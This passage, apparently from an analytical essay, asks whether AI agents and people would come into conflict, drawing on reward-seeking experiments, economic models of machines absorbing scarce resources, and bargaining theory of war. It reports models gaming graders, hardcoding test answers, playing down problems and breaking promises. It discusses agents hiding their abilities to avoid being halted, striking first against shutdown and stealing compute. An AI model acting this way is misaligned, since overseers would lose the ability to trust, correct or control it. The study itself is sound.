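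This experiment separates motives from other explanations better than the survival studies do. Both copies got the same prompt, so the wording of the task cannot explain why they behaved differently. They differed in what they believed would earn a reward. Højmark and colleagues kept descriptions of how AI models behave out of the documents, because the copies might have imitated those descriptions.

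They also checked the method on models with known preferences by training three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did. In a separate check, a gpt-oss-120b model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward had an average gap of 86 points in one coding style, compared with 33 for the original.

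The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The study was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

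More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simplified mathematical model, proposes this as a hypothesis. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking.

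Suppose a developer divides 10,000 practice attempts equally among 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind of task has 100 chances to earn a reward, while working out what the grader wants could earn one in all 10,000. Human-level agents would need very varied training because they would have to do most kinds of office work.

Reward-seeking already affects ordinary work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives examples such as writing the expected answers to tests directly into a program and playing down problems in a report. It describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to a motive to score well. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a late version of o3 answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray piece of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones.

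Wanting high marks is like a student's wish to please an examiner, but it lacks most of what makes human needs cause conflict. A high score takes up no land and hardly any electricity, and one agent's score doesn't have to lower another's. The danger is that an agent might try to take control of the grading, or that nobody can predict what it will do when no one is grading it. Højmark and colleagues' test cannot show whether a model wants approval for its own sake. A model that pleased its grader only to avoid changes to its goals would get the same result, but might behave very differently once it thought nobody could change it.

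### Lasting preferences and emotions

A need can cause a long conflict only if it lasts or keeps coming back. Some evidence suggests that models can care about what they will be like later. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action might become a habit if training reinforced it. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be. It did this without being asked, in tasks that did not mention training. The goals it was protecting seemed to be ones its developers would approve of, but a model could protect harmful goals in the same way.

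Models' claims about their feelings are much less stable. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Ziqian Zhong (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, by letting it choose the reward for each of its own answers. Zhong repeated this 60 times with the same starting model and the same questions in the same order. The original model always denied having feelings. After training, many versions claimed to have feelings or to be conscious, and a few claimed to be suffering. Some took on new identities, including "the Guardian Angel of China". Many also answered yes to almost any question.

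Zhong calls this a toy project, and larger models may be more consistent. But if 60 copies of one model can describe themselves so differently after similar training, an agent's statement that it is suffering is weak evidence of what it would do to stop the suffering.

Emotional language can affect an agent's decisions even if there is no feeling behind it. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which emotions influenced language models' choices in games and ethical dilemmas much as they influence people's. But the researchers also report that many models' emotional tendencies differ from ours, and that models' strategic choices depend on context. An agent that bargains harder after reading that it is angry has responded to its prompt. To show that the agent had a need, an experimenter would have to find that it gave something up to change its situation. For example, the experimenter could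 let an agent that complained about an abusive customer transfer the customer to a colleague, but lower the score for its work if it did. If the agent reliably chose the transfer, however the offer was worded, its complaint would deserve to be taken more seriously.

Researchers can also look inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found internal signals that tracked whether the model could exploit its environment for reward. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is stronger evidence than any of the model's statements about itself, because it shows that the representation helped to cause the behaviour. If researchers found a similar representation of an agent's own survival, they could suppress it and see whether the agent stopped attacking its neighbours.

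Højmark and colleagues think their method of changing beliefs could reveal other motives too. In the experiment with starving agents, researchers could teach one copy of GPT-4o that agents who die in the simulation later resume with their memories intact, and teach another copy that death is permanent. Both copies would read the same prompt and face the same hungry neighbour. If only the second copy attacked, it would be hard to attribute the attack to the story.

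## When people and machines need the same resources

The third premise of the argument for conflict is that AI agents will need resources that people also need. Whatever their motives, the agents must run on chips, which need electricity and buildings on land, and people need all three too. But agents that use these resources won't necessarily leave people with less, because they may also help produce more. A tractor burns fuel, but a farm with a tractor can feed more people than a farm without one. Whether human-level agents leave people with more or less depends on how much the agents produce for what they use, and on who owns the things nobody can make more of, such as land.

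### A model with two populations

Economists usually treat people as workers and consumers, and machines as equipment that firms invest in. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek describes both in the same terms. Both supply labour and absorb resources. Their *absorption* is the resources they use up to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," as Korinek put it in an article from the Darden School of Business.

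This model applies even if the labour-and-engineering view is right and agents have no wants of their own. If a company adds a rack of chips whenever the rack will earn back its cost, the machine population grows, much as a rabbit population grows when there is plenty of grass.

In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), a later version, Korinek writes total output as:

Y = F(AₕLₕ, AₘLₘ, T)

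Lₕ and Lₘ are the amounts of human and machine labour, and Aₕ and Aₘ are how productive each kind is. T is a fixed factor such as land or energy, which nobody can make more of. F is the rule that turns these inputs into output. People and machines between them absorb everything the economy produces:

Xₕ + Xₘ = Y

Here Xₕ is the total that people absorb and Xₘ the total that machines absorb. A population grows if it gets more than it needs to maintain its size and shrinks if it gets less. Korinek looks for the combinations of people and machines at which both populations stay the same size.

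Since T is fixed, each extra worker adds less than the one before, just as the hundredth farmer on a small island adds less to the harvest than the tenth. An extra machine leaves more for people if it adds more to output than it absorbs. Korinek finds that unproductive machines absorb more than they add from the start, so they immediately compete with people for resources. Productive machines at first add more than they absorb, which lets more people live. But as their numbers grow, each one adds less, until an extra machine no longer adds as much as it absorbs.

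He also works out how productive the machines have to be. He takes a simple case in which machines can replace people completely:

Y = Tᵅ (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how much output depends on the fixed factor. If sₕ and sₘ are the amounts that one person and one machine must absorb to keep going, machines let more people live when:

(1 − α) × Aₘ ÷ sₘ > Aₕ ÷ sₕ

A machine must do more work than a person for each unit of resources it uses, and the difference must be larger the more land matters. This is because an extra worker shares the land with everyone already there, and so adds less than the average worker produces. If α is one half, machines must be more than twice as efficient as people.

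### The model in numbers

The following example is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that a person and a machine do equal work, that each person absorbs 1 unit of output and each machine 0.1, and that Nₕ people and Nₘ machines produce:

Y = 10√(Nₕ + Nₘ)

The table shows how many people the economy can support as the number of machines grows, using Korinek's simple case with α equal to one half and 100 units of land. With no machines, 100 people produce 100 units of output and consume all of it.

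| Machines | Total output | Absorbed by machines | People supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 222 | 200 | 22 | 178 |
| 2,222 | 500 | 222 | 278 |
| 6,222 | 800 | 622 | 178 |
| 8,000 | 900 | 800 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

An extra worker adds 5 ÷ √(Nₕ + Nₘ) to output. With 100 people and no machines, the first machine adds 0.5, five times the 0.1 it uses for upkeep. With 278 people and 2,222 machines, there are 2,500 workers, and one more machine adds only as much as it uses. Every machine after that uses more than it adds, and people have to make up the difference.

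Output rises with each row of the table. An economy with 10,000 machines and no people is ten times as large as one with 100 people and no machines, so no one could tell from economic growth figures that people were being displaced.

If a machine does only a tenth of a person's work but still absorbs 0.1, the first machine adds about 0.05, half of what it absorbs. Ten such machines do one person's work and absorb one person's share, so every ten displace one person, and a thousand displace everyone. The first machine would have to do a fifth of a person's work to break even.

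One of two important assumptions in the model is that people have more children whenever they can feed them, as Thomas Malthus believed. Birth rates in rich countries suggest otherwise. If the population stayed at 100, the gains would raise living standards instead. Each person would have 2.6 units to live on with 2,400 machines, but would be back to 1 with 8,000. With more machines than that, people would be worse off than if nobody had invented them.

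The other assumption is that T stays fixed. Doubling the land and energy would double every number in the table, so an economy that found new energy fast enough could keep adding machines without crowding people out. Drexler's hope that AI will multiply resources a thousandfold depends on T growing faster than the number of machines. But companies can copy software in minutes and need years to build a power station.

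Korinek also asks what happens in the long run if machines keep getting more productive. He proves that both the human population and what an extra human worker adds to output will shrink towards zero, with three exceptions:

1. People keep ownership of everything except what machines need for their upkeep.
2. Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into the things people consume.
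3. Machines need something that only human labour can help produce.

The third exception, that machines need human labour, protects people today because somebody has to build the data centres and repair the cables. It would protect them less as robots improved. The second, that people and machines need different resources, looks doubtful for land and energy. Agents don't eat wheat, but the solar panels that power them could take up wheat fields. The remaining exception is ownership, which matters so much because people can get a share of output only by earning it, owning something or being given it.

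### What freely copied workers earn

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that wages would collapse if workers could be copied. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he imagines an emulation who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to lend her the money to buy hardware for a copy of herself. The copy would start in debt but could earn a lawyer's fees, so she agrees as long as she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, and the copy then gets the same offer.

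Each new copy adds to the supply of legal work and pushes fees down. The copying stops only when fees reach the lowest amount that any such lawyer would accept. Even if most lawyers hated the idea of being copied, copies of the few willing ones would soon do most of the legal work and bring everyone's fees down to that level, unless those few conspired to keep fees up.

In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two workers to compete for the job. If it cost $10 million to train a lawyer and there were a million copies, each copy would have to earn back only $10 for its training. If the hardware cost $2 an hour, lawyers' pay would be not far above $2 an hour.

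Hanson's argument holds even if the copies have no needs, because the owners of agents that want nothing will undercut each other instead. But the copies must be cheap to run, and emulations may not be. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a forum post, estimates that an emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, which is too expensive to threaten anyone's salary. GPT-5 could already do some debugging jobs for far less than an engineer would cost. The argument therefore applies sooner to ordinary AI agents than to the emulations Hanson had in mind.

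So far, machines have mostly raised wages. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson explains that while computers do only a few jobs, they make workers in the other jobs more valuable, much as better carriages made horses more valuable. Once computers can do most jobs, they replace people as cars replaced horses, and wages fall along with the price of computers. In his example, this change raises annual economic growth from 4.3 per cent to 45 per cent.

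The one exception he allows is that customers might pay extra for a real person to serve them, as a mark of status. If they kept spending a steady share of their income on such services, wages would rise with the economy. The economist Pascual Restrepo is less hopeful in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He accepts that people may go on working in hotels and theatres, but he assumes that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch. An AI therapist, for example, might be available at any hour and know its patient perfectly. If he is right, no job can pay more than it would cost to have a computer do it. The two disagree about what customers will prefer, and nobody can settle that until customers can choose between a person and a machine.

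The speed of any fall in wages depends on what is scarce. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology (A), labour (L), capital such as factories and roads (K), and land (W):

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Suppose the exponents a, b and c are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and AI makes the workforce a hundred times larger. If nothing else changes, wages fall to 16 per cent of their old level. If factories and roads also multiply a hundredfold, wages fall only to 63 per cent, and technology 1.6 times as productive would fully restore them. A shortage of factories could therefore lower wages much more quickly than a shortage of land.

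This is why, according to the essay, wages could hold up or even rise for many years after AI can do every job. But technology cannot improve forever, since even 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. Once progress slowed, scarce land and energy would push wages down again. The essay's rough guess is a one in three chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

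### Gains from trade without a living wage

A common reply is that people will always have a *comparative advantage* in some kind of work. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than others would, even if those others are better at the task. Suppose an AI agent can write ten reports or design two gardens in an hour, and a person can write one report or design one garden. The agent gives up five reports for each garden it designs, while the person gives up only one, so the person should design gardens and buy reports.

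But suppose too that anyone can run another copy of the agent for $1 an hour. An agent's reports then cost 10 cents each and its gardens 50 cents, so the person can't charge more than 50 cents for a garden. An hour of gardening earns him enough to buy five reports, when he could have written only one himself in that time. He gains a great deal from trade, but 50 cents an hour is too little to feed himself.

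Epoch AI's essay makes the same point in general terms. Comparative advantage means that two parties do better by specialising and trading than by working alone, but it sets no minimum on what either earns. Restrepo adds that the theory does not guarantee the weaker party a line of work to itself. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods and set the price of each, as the agents do with reports and gardens.

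If trading with machines pays so badly, people might ignore them and trade only with each other. Restrepo argues from this that total wages could not fall, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. In an efficient economy, workers as a whole must therefore earn at least that much, though some could still lose heavily while others gained.

Restrepo acknowledges that the argument works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land and energy are scarce too, the people in the zone would have to compete for them with the AI economy. A village that wanted to farm in the old way would have to pay as much for its fields as a data centre would, though it would be much safer if it already owned them. Restrepo expects AI to ease the problem by increasing the supply of energy and usable land.

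### What ownership changes

The example with 100 people shows that people's total income can rise while their wages fall. Without machines, the workers earn 50 units in wages and the landowners collect 50 in rent. With 2,400 machines, the people's wages fall to 10 and the rent rises to 250. The income of someone with an equal share of the land rises from 1 unit to 2.6, while the income of someone with no land falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

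Hanson and Restrepo both expect something like this. In Hanson's model, wages fall below what a person needs to live on, but the average person's income rises quickly if people keep a constant share of the world's capital. Restrepo notes that even if AI used up land and other scarce resources, wages and rents together would still rise, and people own the land. Both results are about people as a group, and many people own little besides their ability to work. Hanson told io9 that most people would need other assets to survive, and in 1994 he advised readers to start buying shares and property. He preferred that governments accept the copies, but if voters forced politicians to act, he thought a tax on copies that compensated the losers would be better than a ban. He warned against especially heavy taxes and conceded that political systems often fail to make such deals.

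The results also assume that people remain the owners. In the first version of the example, where the human population can grow, the number of machines stops at 2,222 if people own all the land, because no owner would pay for a machine that adds less than its upkeep. Korinek remarks that such machines could even be legally free, but would be "emancipated but broke", since their wages would only just cover their upkeep. If machines owned some of the land, they could spend the rent on more copies. The table shows the sizes at which the two populations would settle.

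| Share of land that people own | Machines | People | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,222 | 278 | 0.10 |
| Half | 5,560 | 203 | 0.07 |
| 21 per cent | 8,000 | 100 | 0.06 |
| None | 10,000 | 0 | 0.05 |

Agents that wanted nothing would have no reason to hold land or to spend rental income on copies of themselves, and agents without legal rights could not own land. If agents did want property and could own it, Korinek expects that they might accumulate it by being more productive than people, or just more patient. Suppose agents owned 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvested nearly everything they earned, so that their wealth grew by 5 per cent a year while people's grew by 2 per cent. They would own half of all wealth after about 160 years.

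Agents could also control property that people legally own. Korinek points out that large technology companies already use huge amounts of resources to maintain and improve themselves, while their shareholders have very little control. If agents ran such a company and the shareholders couldn't follow what it did, it might keep buying land and chips long after this stopped benefiting the shareholders.

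He says governments could respond by giving everyone a regular income large enough to live on, steering technology toward using fewer scarce resources, or setting up a "human reservation" that gives people restricted property rights. Presumably the restriction would stop people from selling property they need to survive. An income would have to keep rising as agents bid up the price of food, but agents could not outbid people for land that nobody could sell.

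### If computing time can be stolen

All these calculations assume that agents, or their owners, pay for what they use. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the danger from emulations depends heavily on whether this is true. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but it is more likely to upset the balance between nations if computing time is easy to steal.

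Theft matters because paying for hardware limits the number of copies. An agent that rents its chips can add a copy only if somebody expects the copy to earn the rent, but an agent that breaks into other people's servers can keep multiplying until it runs out of servers it can break into. In the example, even if people owned every acre and every chip, stolen computing could push the machine population far above 2,222. Korinek mentions that computer viruses, which have no wants, already absorb resources without paying for them.

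Human property would not be safe just because most agents respected it. Hanson expects emulations to respect human property in order to protect their own, but a thief that copies itself can outnumber the honest agents, even if it starts out as one in a million. People could also steal emulations. Hanson warns that if pirates stole a single copy of an emulation, millions of its copies might end up working as slaves.

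Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it arrived early, while processors are slow, because its effects would then be more gradual. They also tentatively favour developing it openly, because computers can probably be made secure. If computers can't be, openness would be more dangerous, since anyone who stole computing time would already have the software to run on it.

### Data centres today

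Today's AI systems own nothing, and the companies that run them pay for their electricity. The International Energy Agency reported in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than the year before, while the world's total use grew by 3 per cent. Use by data centres that specialise in AI grew by 50 per cent, according to the trade publication Enlit's report on the same research.

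Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected them to invest 75 per cent more in 2026. Most of the money went on data centres, and the companies' investment now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026). When Korinek described technology companies as early examples of his artificial agents, he was impressed that they had spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018.

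Data centres still use a small share of the world's electricity. The IEA expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today but only about 3 per cent of the world total. In 2025, industry, household appliances and commercial buildings did more than data centres to increase demand, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). If data centres' use kept growing by 17 per cent a year after 2030 and all other use grew by 3 per cent, data centres would use half the world's electricity by about 2057. This calculation is not a forecast, because it ignores the limits on chips and power stations. It also ignores the fall in the energy needed for each AI task, although cheaper tasks have so far led people to use AI more.

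Pressure on electricity supplies is much greater in some places than in others. Electricity is hard to send between distant grids, so spare capacity on another continent doesn't help a household near a cluster of data centres. The IEA projects that data centres will account for almost half of the growth in electricity demand in the US up to 2030, and more than half in Japan.

In March 2026, Americans searched Google for electricity prices about eight times as often as the historical average, and more than one in ten of those searches also mentioned AI, according to *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (USAFacts, 2026). The searches show that people are worried and that many suspect AI, but not how much of anyone's bill is due to data centres, since fuel prices and the cost of repairing old power lines can also raise bills.

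Disputes over new data centres are between people. Residents may object to the noise or the loss of farmland, and households may object to paying for power lines that mainly serve a technology company. The company supports the project, as do the landowner who wants to sell and perhaps a mayor who wants the tax revenue. These disputes are good evidence that AI uses resources people also need, but no evidence that AI systems want those resources for themselves.

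### Displacement without violence

People could lose most of what they live on through many ordinary sales and leases. Suppose a hectare of farmland earns $500 a year from wheat and $5,000 from solar panels that power a data centre. One farmer after another leases out his land, pleased with the price, and bread becomes more expensive. People who own land or shares hardly notice, while people who live on wages, which may also be falling, move into smaller homes or go without.

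*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose economic power without any AI systems conspiring to seize it. In the milder version, people stay rich or become richer, but their share of the economy shrinks until they have little say in what it produces. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. They might still have endless cheap entertainment but too little to eat, because entertainment mostly needs computing, while food needs land.

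Korinek argues that an economy could impoverish people without collapsing for lack of customers. Machines use resources too, so they, or the companies that run them, can be the customers. A mine could sell metal to a chip factory, the factory could sell chips to a data centre, and the data centre could sell engineering services to the mine.

Even an economy that people designed to serve them might drift in this direction. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a 2023 model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can make either goods for people or more copies of itself. Occasionally a mutant machine makes more copies than it should. If buyers can't reliably tell mutants from normal machines, prices can't steer resources away from the mutants, so they spread through the market without breaking into anything or attacking anyone. In every stable outcome, AI then produces only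 more AI and people consume nothing. The result depends on how well people can inspect what they buy, which is a reason to work on telling AI systems apart.

Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might fail to stop this by voting. A government would have less reason to listen to people if it needed fewer of them as workers and soldiers and got most of its revenue from AI companies instead of their taxes. The companies could also spend some of their profits on influencing politicians and public opinion.

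*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. An interruption or a slow change in prices would give voters time to respond, but a slow change is also easy to ignore. If expensive land and housing led people to have somewhat fewer children, so that the population shrank by 1 per cent a year, it would fall by half in 69 years and by nine-tenths in 229, without anyone going hungry.

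## When opposed interests lead to violence

A town can lose its farmland and electricity to data centres without violence. The fourth premise of the argument for conflict is that people and agents would at some point stop settling such disputes through sales, lawsuits and bargains, and start using force. This needs explaining because war is wasteful and still ends in some division of what is left, so both sides would have done better to agree on that division at the start.

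In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argues that the central puzzle about war is why the two sides didn't find a settlement that both preferred to fighting. Showing that each side had something to gain from fighting is not enough to explain this.

### Why a peaceful deal usually exists

Suppose agents and people are in dispute over a prize of size 1, such as control of a region's electricity. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. The agents would win with probability p, and fighting would cost them cₐ and people cₕ, measured in the same units as the prize. On average, war is worth p − cₐ to the agents and 1 − p − cₕ to people. Both sides therefore prefer peace if the agents' share, x, satisfies:

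p − cₐ < x < p + cₕ

This is the bargaining range. Its width is cₐ + cₕ, the total cost of the war, so a deal acceptable to both sides exists whenever fighting costs anything.

If people and the agents are dividing a supply of electricity worth 1, the agents have a 40 per cent chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, then war is worth an average of 0.3 to the agents and 0.5 to people. Both sides would do better with any deal that gives the agents between 0.3 and 0.5. Such a deal need not be fair, because the range depends on each side's chance of winning. If the agents' chance were 80 per cent, the range would be 0.7 to 0.9, and people would have to give up most of the electricity to keep the peace.

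Fearon also assumes that neither side likes to gamble. Fear of loss, one of the human-like needs, makes a deal easier to find. Suppose each side values each extra bit of the prize less than the last, so that a quarter of the prize is worth half as much as the whole. With the same odds and costs as before, the agents would accept as little as 0.09 of the prize, and people would concede as much as 0.75. An agent that wanted only to make as many copies of itself as possible would not be cautious in this way, because two data centres would be worth exactly twice as much to it as one.

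Some prizes are hard to divide. For example, people either can switch an agent off or they can't. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself, because the side that gives way can get something else in return, and the two sides can take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that the underlying problem in such disputes is trust, because a coin toss would settle them if the loser could be relied on to accept the result.

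Pride can also rule out a deal. Suppose the agents would rather fight than accept less than half of the electricity, because anything less would be an insult, and people refuse on principle to give machines more than 40%. They then go to war even though both know each side's chances of winning. Agents that wanted nothing but electricity would accept 35%. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of economists' models, acknowledges that pride or ideology can leave no acceptable compromise.

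### Disagreement about who would win

Now suppose the agents wrongly believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning. They think fighting is worth 0.6 and demand at least that much. People still put the agents' chance at 40 per cent and will concede at most 0.5, so no deal satisfies both.

In general, the range disappears when the two estimates differ by more than the total cost of war, which is 0.2 here. A more destructive war would allow a larger gap between the estimates. If war cost each side 0.2, the agents would settle for 0.5 and people would concede up to 0.6.

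The two sides could try to compare what they know, but each gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is. Fearon describes how Russia underestimated Japan before their 1904 war. Japan could not correct the mistake by announcing that its forces were good, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan would have been less likely to work.

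Goldstein thinks that such mistakes are especially likely between people and AI. People can't work out an AI system's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. The two sides have never fought, and they would use unfamiliar weapons against very different targets. Nerve gas, for example, doesn't affect software. Engineers can't read an AI system's plans from its inner workings, and a system that behaved predictably in tests may behave unexpectedly elsewhere.

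These problems make the odds hard to estimate, but war becomes likely only if the two sides estimate them differently. Goldstein suggests they might, because agents may analyse evidence in ways that people don't. He adds that people who assume agents will always be docile will treat victory as certain. In the example, such people would offer the agents at most 0.1, while agents that knew the true odds would insist on 0.3. Wrongly believing that AI will want nothing for itself could therefore help to cause a war.

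Agents may also have a reason to hide their strength. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) analyses a game in which people would halt any AI system they knew was highly capable. If such systems are fairly rare and hiding their abilities has small enough drawbacks, all of them hide their abilities, including those that share people's goals. The result depends on the systems wanting to keep running, so a human-like desire to survive would make the problem worse.

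Human-like motivations would help in other respects, because we could better judge how much an agent minded losing its computing time if it minded for reasons we share. But uncertainty about how much the other side minds such losses is the kind that is easier to overcome. Baliga and Sjöström explain that if both sides know the odds, and are unsure only how much the other minds fighting, a mediator can guarantee peace by proposing shares in proportion to strength. In the example, the agents would get a share of 0.4, and both sides would prefer this division to war however little they mind fighting.

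If the sides are unsure of each other's strength, no way of bargaining can guarantee peace. A strong side must receive more or it will fight, so a weak side will pretend to be strong unless doing so carries some risk of war. Understanding the AI agents' human-like motivations would not remove this uncertainty, because knowing that an agent is proud or lonely would not help us work out how many power stations it could disable.

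### Promises that may not last

Two sides that agree on who is likely to win a war may still fight if one of them is getting stronger. Suppose there is a prize worth 1 this year and another next year, and whoever wins a war this year takes both. War reduces people's payoff by 0.2 and the agents' by 0.1. People have a 70 per cent chance of winning now, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 to them.

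If people keep the peace, they can get at most the whole prize this year. Next year, the agents will refuse any share worth less to them than fighting. If their chance of winning has risen to 80 per cent, they will insist on at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. That leaves people with 0.3 and a two-year total of 1.3, which is better than war. If the agents' chance has risen to 95 per cent, they will insist on at least 0.85. People then get at most 1.15 in total, and would do better to attack first.

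The war is still a waste, because fighting this year is worth only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the agents. If they promised to take only 0.6 of next year's prize, they would gain by keeping the peace, and people would get 1.4. But nothing would stop the agents from demanding 0.85 next year. People attack because they cannot rely on the promise, even if they never expect the agents to attack them. Fearon similarly thinks states start such wars because they fear the peace they would have to accept later.

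The example favors people because it assumes that the agents will settle for the least they would accept. In Fearon's version, the side that is getting stronger makes the later demand and leaves the other side with the least it will accept. The table shows how this affects people's choice.

| | Agents' chance rises to 80% | Agents' chance rises to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Value to people of fighting now | 1.2 | 1.2 |
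| Most that peace can bring if the agents settle for their minimum | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| Most that peace can bring if the agents make the later demand | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the agents make the later demand, people attack whenever the agents' chance will rise above 60 per cent. If the agents settle for their minimum, people attack only if it will rise above 90 per cent.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to gain power quickly. Models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly, and they can help to build their successors. Sudden gains are the most dangerous because they leave the two sides no time to adjust the terms of an agreement, which they could do if power shifted gradually.

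Some deals would themselves shift power. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the English king Ethelred, who paid Danish invaders to leave, but they came back for more. Chips would be an especially bad bribe, since agents could use them to run more copies and be stronger in the next dispute. A series of small, short-term deals can still avoid war if power grows smoothly with wealth and the side being paid can keep the peace for at least a while. Goldstein also sees the problem of shifting power in disputes over off-switches and self-improvement, where even a partial concession would make one side stronger.

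People may do better by halting the development of more capable AI than by going to war. In Mohseni's model, a halt lets them keep the terms they already have. If the agents' chance of winning in the example stayed at 30 per cent, people could get up to 1.5 over the two years without fighting. They would lose whatever better AI might have produced, and the halt would fail if even one country with enough chips carried on with development.

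Software might also be able to make promises that people can't. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni imagines AI systems that verifiably commit to a program for negotiating with each other. If people could check such a program, agents could bind themselves to take only a 0.6 share. But incompatible commitments can also cause a fight. If one party has committed to accepting no less than 50 per cent and the other no less than 70, neither can back down.

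Whether human-like motivations would help prevent violence depends on which ones the agents had. A desire for unlimited copies would speed up the shift in power and make it hard for people to believe any promise to stop growing. Agents that were content with their lives would have less reason to demand new terms. Goldstein mentions that a rising state may be less likely to demand them when it profits from trade with its rival. An agent that took pride in its honesty might really settle for 0.6, but people would have to believe that it would. They have little reason to believe this, given that a late version of o3 usually broke its promise in the reward-seeking experiment.

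### The advantage of striking first

Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight. But each would like even more to shoot the other in the back, so without a sheriff neither can trust the other to leave him alone.

Agents and people might each gain by striking first. Agents might want to seize power stations before people could cut off their electricity, and people might want to cut it off before that happened. Suppose the two sides are dividing something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. The agents' chance of winning it all is 55 per cent if they strike first but only 25 per cent if people do. The agents then need a share of at least 0.45 to make waiting worthwhile, but people will concede no more than 0.35, because they can expect 0.65 from striking first. A deal could still leave both better off than war, but one side would always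 be tempted to break it.

Fearon doubts that the temptation to strike first often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the temptation more often makes other causes of war worse by narrowing the range of workable deals.

Baliga and Sjöström show how fear can spread when neither side knows what the other is like. A few aggressive parties would attack no matter what they expected the other side to do. Some peaceful but nervous parties attack in case they are facing an aggressive one, and calmer parties then attack in case they are facing a nervous one. Under some conditions everyone attacks, even if aggressive parties are extremely rare. One condition is that everyone would attack if they expected to be attacked.

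Fear of loss usually restrains conflict, but it helps start one between people and these agents, because an agent that fears being switched off has a reason to strike first. An agent without that fear would have the same reason if it cared only about its task, since it couldn't finish the task once switched off. An agent that cared enough about people to accept being switched off would be safer, and people would have less reason to strike first if they could recognise such agents.

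### Keeping a war limited

Even enemies usually do less damage than they could. They may spare prisoners, avoid attacking cities or forgo chemical weapons, because each hopes the other will do the same. Goldstein models this choice as the game below, which lists the agents' payoff first and people's second.

| | People fight a limited war | People fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Agents fight a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
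| Agents fight a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Each side does best by matching the other. With these payoffs, a side should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the other will. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies coordinate on restraint by relying on *focal points*, obvious lines that each expects the other to notice. A coastline works well because an army either crosses the water or doesn't. Similarly, a complete ban on poison gas is clearer than an agreement to use only a little.

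Goldstein worries that people and AI would have few limits that both sides would agree to observe in a war. If any agent could join the fighting, there might be no AI civilians for people to offer to spare in exchange for the safety of their own. Agents might have no cities, and their data centres might be in human cities, where bombing them would kill people. Germs would harm only people, so the agents would give up a weapon and gain nothing if both sides promised not to use them.

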